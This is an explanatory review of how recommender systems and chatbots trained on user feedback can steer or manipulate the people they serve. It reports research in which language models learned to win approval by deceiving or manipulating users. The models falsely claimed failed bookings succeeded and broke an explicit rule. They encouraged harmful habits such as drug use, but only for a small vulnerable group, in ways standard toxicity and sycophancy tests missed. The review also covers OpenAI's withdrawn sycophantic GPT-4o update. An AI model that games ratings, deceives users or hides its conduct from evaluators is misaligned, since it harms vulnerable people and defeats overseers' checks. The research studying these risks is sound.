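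The paper models a platform that records ratings in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and learns only the strongest patterns in it. Suppose 80 readers give a popular book a rating of 1 and a niche book 0, while 20 readers do the opposite. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of readers who prefer that book, or 8.9 for the popular book and 4.5 for the niche one. If the platform can detect only patterns stronger than 5, it misses the niche readers' taste and recommends the popular book to everybody.

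Now suppose that 40 of the popular book's readers also rate the niche book, at 0.9. The weaker pattern rises to 5.3, and the platform detects it. The 20 niche readers now get the book they want. Their 40 helpers still get the popular book because they rated it higher, but they would have received the niche book if they had rated it above 1. A campaign therefore has to exaggerate enough for the platform to detect the minority's preference, but not so much that its members' recommendations get worse. The paper gives an algorithm for finding a suitable rating when one exists.

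These campaigns are a protest against the platform, but the platform can gain from them. Its recommendations improve, and it also benefits from the extra engagement if it values engagement for its own sake. In the illustration, total ratings rise from 100 to 136.

The researchers also tried this with records from the book site Goodreads, training a small language model to recommend young-adult books. In some versions of the data, 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books pretended to have read niche ones. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers the campaign was meant to help, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. This shows that the method can work, but it is not evidence that existing campaigns have succeeded, because few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers.

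People with worse intentions can use the same method. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) mentions users who generate spam-like activity to promote a favourite musician, or write glowing reviews to get a product recommended. A platform that sees a sudden rise in ratings for an obscure author cannot easily tell whether readers are trying to correct unfair neglect or the author's friends are inflating the ratings.

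### Useful control or extra work?

Steering can help both the user and the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), the platform eventually settles on one set of videos to recommend. If a user clicks on everything they enjoy, a few atypical comedy videos may lead the platform to settle on the wrong set. Ignoring those videos makes the user's record less accurate about comedy, but the user gets a better feed and the platform gets more clicks.

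Whether steering corrupts the data depends partly on what the data are for. Suppose someone skips a gripping video because they don't want a feed full of similar videos. The skip misleads the platform about how much they would enjoy that video, but accurately reflects the feed they want. This is a bigger problem for engineers who need to know how people respond to particular videos than for engineers who want to build a feed that people are happy with.

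The burden falls mostly on users, who have to give up things they enjoy or find ways to hide them. Some participants in Cen and colleagues' study keep several YouTube accounts, open links in private browsing mode, or worry when a friend with different tastes searches for something on their phone. About 30 per cent of the TikTok users whom Haupt and colleagues surveyed would watch a wider range of videos if the app had a mode that did not record what they watched. For some the reason was embarrassment, while others wanted to explore without filling their feed with related videos.

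People who try to protect their own opinions can end up giving up even more. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less often each time they notice that their views have moved too far from where they began. This limits the change because, in the model, people's opinions drift back when they stop clicking. But if the recommendations and the opinions of a user's friends both stay far from the user's original view, the user's chance of clicking falls towards zero. The user then keeps their opinion by giving up the recommendations, including ones they would have enjoyed. The strategy is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their views, and it works only if they notice those views gradually changing.

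It is uncertain how many people bear these burdens. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically, which seems to conflict with surveys in which about half of people say they steer. Both could be right, because someone who avoids one advertisement a month counts as a strategic user in a survey even though nearly all of their clicks are sincere.

It is also unclear whether steering works. People act on guesses about how an algorithm learns, and if they guess wrong, they could skip a video they would have enjoyed without changing their recommendations. The music experiment could not test this, because the player did not adapt to what participants did during the sessions. Cen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether people who steer end up better off.

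Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms can use explicit feedback, such as following a creator or asking to see less of something, without worrying about strategic behaviour. Their reason is that people can give this feedback without having to choose between enjoying a video now and getting better recommendations later. This is too optimistic, at least for the "like" button. The participant who hated the Blink-182 song gave it a thumbs-up because there was no button for "more punk, but not this song".

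## Language models trained on their users' approval

Assistants such as ChatGPT show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and companies can train their next models on these ratings. Users rate replies for free, whereas companies have to pay annotators to judge them. Users also reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, while a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its replies. A model trained on users' ratings can therefore learn what pleases particular kinds of people, including those who like bad advice.

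Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. The models learned "feedback gaming", or earning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task well. The researchers avoided the word "tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation still wants a ticket but doesn't know that no ticket was booked.

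### How thumbs-up training works

The developer collects users' conversations with the current model, along with any ratings. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like those users gave a thumbs-up and less likely to produce replies like those they gave a thumbs-down. The process repeats with the updated model, so each round changes the replies people see and therefore the ratings available for the next round.

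Williams and colleagues ran this loop with language models in place of users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. A second language model read a description of the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. Models were very bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as people do, so the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Out of 160 conversations, they would use ten as positive examples and ten as negative examples, and discard the other 140.

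The researchers updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. The model's replies vary at random, and training strengthens whichever variations earn better ratings, without any special means of searching for manipulative ones.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model did not have to plan far ahead. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect that better methods would make manipulation more effective over long conversations.

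### What the model learned in four settings

The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the trained model never saw the same one twice in a run and could not rely on memorising successful replies.

| Setting | Sub-environments | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
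|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it, even when it involved drugs, theft or violence |
| Bookings | 4 | Replies that did not mention an error, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | 8 | A good mood after trying something risky | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
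| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a fictional pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to keep colleagues from noticing.

The ratings in the therapy setting follow almost directly from the instructions given to the rating model. For some users in the overspending conversations, the researchers told it that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so affirmation predictably scored well. It was not certain in advance that a safety-trained model would find such replies through random variation alone, but it did so within a few rounds.

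The instructions in the booking setting also made it easier for the model to hide errors, because they stated that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. But the instructions also prohibited giving ticket details that had not come from a successful search, so the model learned to break an explicit rule when doing so improved its ratings.

The advice setting is the only one of the four in which the model changes what people do, and also the least realistic. Users start out unsure whether to try something such as online gambling. If they try it, the simulation has them enjoy it, and their good mood raises the ratings they give for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues accept that this is contrived. A real person who lost money would be in a worse mood, though perhaps not until long after rating the conversation.

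### How a model singles out 2 per cent of its users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who gave high ratings for encouragement, and a larger group, who gave high ratings for being told to stop. Notes at the start of each conversation described gameable users as, for example, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent and making their own decisions.

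Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in nearly all of those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented ratings help explain why. If gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8, the model gets the highest ratings by encouraging the gameable users and giving the others honest advice.

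| The model's behaviour | Average rating with 2 per cent gameable users | Average rating with 50 per cent gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.90 | 5.50 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 5.50 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 | 8.50 |

When 2 per cent of users are gameable, targeting them raises the average rating by only 0.12, which a company watching overall satisfaction could easily miss. But the model is trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. About three of every 160 conversations involve a gameable user, and if the model is honest in all of them, those three get the lowest ratings. Gameable users then supply about three of the ten negative examples. On a real platform, the size of this effect would depend on how often such users rate their conversations.

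In an online summary of the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris from a tiny part of its training data, and it can learn about a rare kind of user in the same way. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, 2 per cent is several million people.

This experiment provides stronger evidence of a learned strategy than the recommender simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans because it includes a comparison. The same model, after the same training, behaved well with users who rewarded good advice, so the harmful behaviour came from the ratings rather than from general damage caused by the training.

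This behaviour was also hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The test questions contained no sign of a gameable user, so they did not trigger the behaviour. The researchers also tried adding safety data to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

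Asking the model to reason in writing before it replied did not help much either. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually after reasoning that this was for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", though they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

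### What the simulation assumed

Critics objected that the researchers had told the model which users were gullible. Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, conceded on a forum that this was "a poor choice on our part that got locked in early on". But Carroll doubted that it had helped the model to misbehave, since a safety-trained model is likely to be more careful with someone described as gullible.

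That reply addresses the concern that the description invited harmful advice. But the description also made gameable users easy to find, which the researchers tested separately. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility, which supports Carroll's point. In another version, the only clues were subtle ones in the users' messages. The model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

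In the hardest version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

However, half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes guessing much more worthwhile. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a higher average rating than honesty only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose the model detects a clue that 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others show. If half of all users are gameable, someone who shows the clue has a 79 per cent chance of being gameable. If only 2 per cent are, the chance is 7 per cent, and honesty would earn the higher average rating. For encouragement to do better at 2 per cent, the clue would have to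 be at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. An explicit note about gullibility can be that reliable. It is less clear whether ordinary conversation provides such a clue, although long chats and an assistant's stored memories of a user give a model much more evidence.

Carroll agreed that more experiments with imperfect clues were needed, but rejected the description of the study as a "toy demonstration". Carroll also pointed out that all users share some weaknesses. No user can see a failed booking attempt, so a model can gain approval by lying about it without identifying which users are gullible.

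A more important limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real people would give such ratings. That is plausible, but the simulated users were perfectly consistent in what they wanted. A real person with an addiction may want encouragement at midnight and be angry about it the next morning, and those ratings would partly cancel out. The researchers did not test real people, because of the cost and the ethical problems, and instead cited a user study by Wen and colleagues as support. The evidence in that study was later questioned in a forum post, and Carroll commented that an attempt to build on the study had led "down a similar rabbit hole".

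Model size seems to matter less, at least within the range tested. The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in those too. But all of these models are small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable people, and better safety training might make it less willing to exploit them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a current product would recognise or exploit such people.

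Some companies were already training on user feedback when the study appeared. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the only platforms publicly known to train this way. The training may have contributed, but the platforms were companion apps, which may also attract more vulnerable people and have weaker safeguards.

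### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, became more flattering after OpenAI added user ratings to its training. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on 25 April. According to the company, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

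OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

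OpenAI did not report training the same model without the new ratings signal, so its account does not show how much of the change in behaviour that signal caused. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. There is also no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the one in the simulation did. The reported flattery was widespread, which is probably why the company noticed it within two days. Flattery aimed at only 2 per cent of users would have been much harder to detect.

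OpenAI relied on favourable A/B tests, and its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time but had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome or harmful. But a longer horizon also increases the reward a system can get from changing its users. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot's reassurance, their satisfaction may stay high for months. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the company can distinguish users the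 chatbot has helped from users who have come to depend on it.

### What flattering answers do to people

OpenAI reported on the model's behaviour but not on any change in its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic AI affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

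They began by measuring how often 11 widely used models endorse what users have done. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that they were. The models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. (The comparable figure for people is zero, but only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict.)

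The models were also given 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The typical model took a clear position on only about 1,430 of them. When models did take a clear position, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time, so the typical model endorsed roughly a tenth of all the actions.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that supported some participants and disapproved of what others had done. All participants answered on seven-point scales.

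| Experiment | Effect of support on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship | Effect on rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In the live chat, supported participants were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received criticism.

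People rated replies labelled as AI-written lower than the same replies labelled as human-written, but the AI label did not reduce how much the replies changed their judgements.

The main weakness is that both chatbots took a side. The gap between the groups could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues looked for a neutral reply as a baseline, but found that people often read neutral replies as support. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot would have misled them. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem by using cases already judged on the forum. All three experiments measured people's stated intentions soon afterwards, not what they went on to do.

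The higher ratings confirm, with real people, an assumption that Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulation. Training a model on these ratings would reward it for taking the user's side, and the people giving the ratings would be less inclined to make peace after a quarrel. The experiments do not show that any of the 11 models learned to flatter through such training. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but models could also learn to be agreeable from their training text.

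### Approval in ordinary use

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and elsewhere have looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements with the model's, or act against their values. Examples include conversations in which a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or writes every message in a romance for the user to copy out.

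Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Milder cases were more frequent, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Claude itself made these classifications. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so the figures for moderate cases are rough.

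In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that the risky behaviour earned the approval. People may simply rate personal conversations more generously than help with a spreadsheet. The risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, though the kind of people leaving ratings may have changed.

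Some users later regretted following the advice. They had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up pressed when the draft appeared would have recorded approval instead. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that many people do want to hand over such decisions, which again raises the question of whether to judge the outcome by what users think at the time or by what they think later.

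According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train models on synthetic examples based on a written statement of how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central. Many developers use that feedback to train a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward for training the language model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher and did not reliably discourage the behaviour, so training without users' thumbs-up ratings would not necessarily remove the incentive.

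In their November 2026 commentary *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers now study sycophancy, test how models respond to delusions and emotional reliance, and have added safeguards. But they describe this work as uneven, mostly run by the developers, and only partly open to outside scrutiny. They call for independent studies that follow people over long periods.

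There is still little evidence on longer use. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding that conversations tend to continue longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. Endorsement may keep people talking, or longer conversations may give a chatbot more chances to endorse a delusion.

Hopkins and colleagues also describe a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a chatbot by text or with one of two kinds of voice. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. To find out what flattery does over time, researchers could randomly assign people to a more or less flattering version of a chatbot for several months, then ask them to rate their early conversations again.

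## What field experiments on live platforms show

Companies routinely run A/B tests on their feeds, and researchers have published some of them. Unlike simulations, these experiments can measure how much a feed changes real people. The reason for the effect is much harder to determine, because outsiders seldom know what the company trained its recommender to do.

### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

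In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, in which twenty-eight celebrities told viewers that it was late and time for bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign as a randomised experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform scores each video for each user by combining predictions of how long they will watch it and whether they will like or share it. For a random 10 per cent of users, it added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip in eight days. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the bonus group saw a reminder, against 2 per cent of the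 control group.

The campaign backfired. During the eight days, the bonus group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. For someone who uses the app for 1.8 hours a day, which is typical, that is a little over two extra minutes. After the campaign, total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. (The standard errors for the campaign week treat each person's eight days as independent, which exaggerates their precision, but both increases are large enough to survive a correction.)

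These averages include the four in five people in the bonus group who never saw a clip. If the clips caused the whole difference between the averages, the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus was about six times that difference. Luo and colleagues estimate this effect as a 93 per cent increase in late-night use, but they divide by the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. Compared with the average for users who did, the increase is about 60 per cent, which is still very large for one short clip.

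Luo and colleagues explain this by "forced exploration". Suppose the recommender underestimates a user's interest in celebrities. It rarely shows that user celebrity videos, so it collects too little data to correct the estimate. The bonus leads it to show one. If the user watches, the recommender updates its estimate and keeps recommending related videos after the bonus has ended. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender's estimates of them became more accurate.

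### Did the algorithm learn, or did the clips persuade?

The best evidence for this account is the make-up of the feed, which the recommender controls. During the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games videos rose by 3.9 per cent (from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of the feed), the share going to celebrity videos rose by 1.5 per cent, and the share going to videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Categories that were already common in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain most. Many of these shifts lasted through the following eight weeks.

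Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities and everything associated with them. They measured separately which videos the recommender offered and what proportion of those videos people played. Advertising should have raised that proportion most for celebrity-related videos, but it rose in almost every category, and the link with celebrity content was weak enough to be due to chance. They infer that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. The campaign probably hadn't made people fonder of the app in general, because time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change.

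This evidence is indirect, since Luo and colleagues could not see the recommender's estimates change. Their account also fits poorly with the fact that games gained more than twice as much as celebrity videos, the category the recommender had supposedly misjudged. If their account is right, the feed should change most for people who previously saw a moderate amount of celebrity content. The study's estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

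Another possibility is that the clips kept some people up late and this became a habit. The platform's scores depend on the time of day, so its night-time feeds may contain more games and fewer books. If they do, people who watch later will get a different mix even if the recommender has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this. A more decisive experiment would keep the campaign's data out of training for a random half of the bonus group. If the recommender's learning sustained the extra viewing, that half's viewing should return to normal once the bonus ended.

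### Feeds and political opinions

The bedtime experiment measured behaviour. Three others also asked people what they thought.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four studies, viewers chose each new video from four recommendations. Some viewers got three recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The team recruited 8,883 people across the four studies, and viewing sessions averaged about 23 minutes.

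For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian app similar to TikTok. From February to December 2023, the app replaced the personalised feeds of about two million people with randomly chosen posts. The analysis compares 63,041 active Hindi-language users from this group with 168,773 who kept the personalised feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 X users in the United States for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They paid each person to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the person follows. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers measured the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

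| Change to the feed | Behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube copy: slanted instead of balanced recommendations | Liberals' choices included 6 percentage points more liberal videos, conservatives' 12 points fewer | Mostly no detectable change; shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for two groups in one study |
| Indian app: random instead of personalised posts | 35 per cent less time on the app and 27 per cent fewer toxic posts viewed in a month | No detectable change; a shift of 5 percentage points would have shown up |
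| X: algorithm switched on | Engagement 0.14 standard deviations higher | Views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: algorithm switched off | Engagement 0.06 standard deviations lower (not significant) | No detectable change (0.02 standard deviations) |

Insensitive measurement does not fully explain the small effects in the YouTube experiment. Liu and colleagues had a good chance of detecting shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale, and they did find that the first video could influence moderates. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than ones that did not. But the sessions were short, and the slanted recommendations did not adapt to each viewer's history, so the experiment did not test a system that learns about someone over months. Liu and colleagues say they cannot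 rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

Among X users who had been using the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't switch. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching did not affect which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

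### Why switching an algorithm off may show nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm on and switching it off have different effects partly because people who turn it off still follow the accounts it led them to. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

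This could explain an earlier result that seemed to show such algorithms had no political influence. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people used the platforms less and the political content they saw changed substantially, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. These users had already been exposed to the algorithm, so the experiment measured the effect of turning it off, not the effect of their earlier exposure.

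A weakness of the comparison on X is that only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were slightly older and more educated than the others and used X more for news. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also respond to it differently in ways that the survey did not measure.

Kalra's experiment also took away an algorithm that people were already using. Users who got random posts instead saw fewer toxic ones, meaning abusive posts such as those attacking India's Muslim minority, but shared a larger proportion of those they saw. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed, and estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1 per cent reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent. Tastes persisted without the algorithm, but it might have helped to form them.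 Users who had previously seen very few toxic posts provide better evidence, because the random feed showed them more, about 13 a month instead of 10. They did not share more toxic posts as a result, but three extra posts a month is a weak test.

The kind of content a feed promotes may matter more than its political balance. In the 2024 experiment on X mentioned earlier, showing people more or less hostile partisan content changed how they felt about the other party. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert suggested that this helps reconcile the mixed results, since changing a feed's ideological balance often has little effect, while targeting animosity has a measurable one. The expert also warned that the experiment took place at the most heated point of an election and measured only short-term effects.

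None of these experiments tested the central claim of Russell's conjecture, that people become more predictable. A person's opinions can move to the right without their clicks becoming easier to guess. To test the claim, researchers could end an experiment by showing both groups the same randomly chosen posts. They could then train a separate model on an equal amount of data from each group and compare how accurately the models predict their own group's responses.

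For now, the closest evidence comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated users from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. Each simulated user's choices became less varied over time under every recommender they tried. Some of this narrowing may come from the simulation's design, because when users choose without a recommendation, 80 per cent of their options are items that are popular or that they have chosen before. Barlacchi and colleagues explain that researchers often rely on simulations because companies share little data and field studies are short.

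### The sceptical case

Freitas-Groff questioned Russell's conjecture in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), arguing that any gain from changing people would be lost in noise or tiny compared with the gain from matching their current tastes. Freitas-Groff also distinguished informing people from changing what they want.

The Indian experiment shows how much a platform gains from matching people's current tastes. People with personalised feeds spent close to seven hours on the app in a month, about 2.5 hours more than people with random feeds. None of the field experiments shows a gain nearly as large from changing what people want.

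A platform that already personalises its feed has collected most of the gain from matching users' tastes. Its engineers are choosing between versions that all match tastes well, so a small advantage from changing users could decide which one they adopt. The relevant comparison is between what the platform can still gain from better matching and from changing users, and no published experiment measures the two separately.

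The argument about noise is weaker for a very large platform, because averages over more people are more precise. The Chinese platform has over 400 million daily users. If daily use varies as much as it did in the bedtime experiment, comparing two groups of 20 million for one day would reveal a difference of about 0.07 per cent. Working out which of several thousand recommendations changed someone's habits a month later is much harder. So noise may hide slow changes from an algorithm that learns from individual histories, even when the company could detect the total effect in an A/B test.

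Freitas-Groff's distinction between preferences and information fits the field results quite well. If Luo and colleagues are right, the bedtime campaign gave the recommender data on tastes that people already had. On X, someone who read different posts about the war in Ukraine could have lowered their opinion of Ukraine's president without changing what they value. A sceptic can therefore accept both results and still deny that recommenders change preferences. But these people's opinions and sleeping hours still changed, so the distinction matters more for Russell's conjecture than for deciding whether a feed has harmed anyone.

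### How far ahead platforms optimise

Platforms have used reinforcement learning with rewards that extend into the future, as Facebook did in an experiment with notifications. A system trained this way could in principle learn to change users in ways that increase its reward only over time. It is difficult to establish how many platforms now train recommenders like this, because a paper can describe a method as reinforcement learning even if it optimises only for the user's next response.

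*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few well-documented cases of reinforcement learning in production. Companies usually confine it to one narrow component of an existing system, and many papers that call their results "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way to train recommenders for satisfaction within a session, calls switching from supervised learning to reinforcement learning costly and risky.

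Among systems already in use, the horizon is often short:

- Pinterest uses reinforcement learning to adjust how its recommender balances different goals. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) explains that the method treats each request as a separate decision and does not explicitly capture later engagement.
- OneRec and OxygenREC are deployed recommenders that learn by reinforcement. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), this training makes them agree with a separate ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward.
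- Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has tested a reinforcement-learning method on live searches. For the offline tests in *SaFRO* (2026), the researchers estimated retention with a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day.

A company can lengthen the horizon without using reinforcement learning. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a reward that counts what a user does after opening a recommended image. If the user later saves or downloads other images in the same session, the original recommendation gets part of the credit:

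reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ is the value of the one after that, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the credit for later actions. If γ is 0.9 and a save is worth 1 point, a save on the user's third action adds 0.81. Pinterest uses these rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

An ordinary supervised model can learn to predict this total. It may then recommend an image that few people save if it tends to lead to many later saves. The model never plans a sequence, but it now takes later behaviour into account, so knowing whether a company uses reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether its recommender has an incentive to influence what people do next. In most sessions, the later saves probably happen because the image was a good starting point for browsing, not because people's tastes changed.

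A session can be long enough for user tampering if people change quickly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender polarised its users within 30 recommendations, and users of the Chinese app receive about 400 videos a day. Real people seem to change much more slowly. In the YouTube experiment, the largest detectable effect of slanted recommendations, compared with balanced ones, was 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale after a session of up to five videos. If change takes weeks, a recommender whose reward stops at the end of a session has little incentive to cause it. The incentive would then come mainly from forecasts of lasting habits, such as Spotify's, or from A/B tests that run long enough to capture the change.

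### What would show that a system had learned to change people

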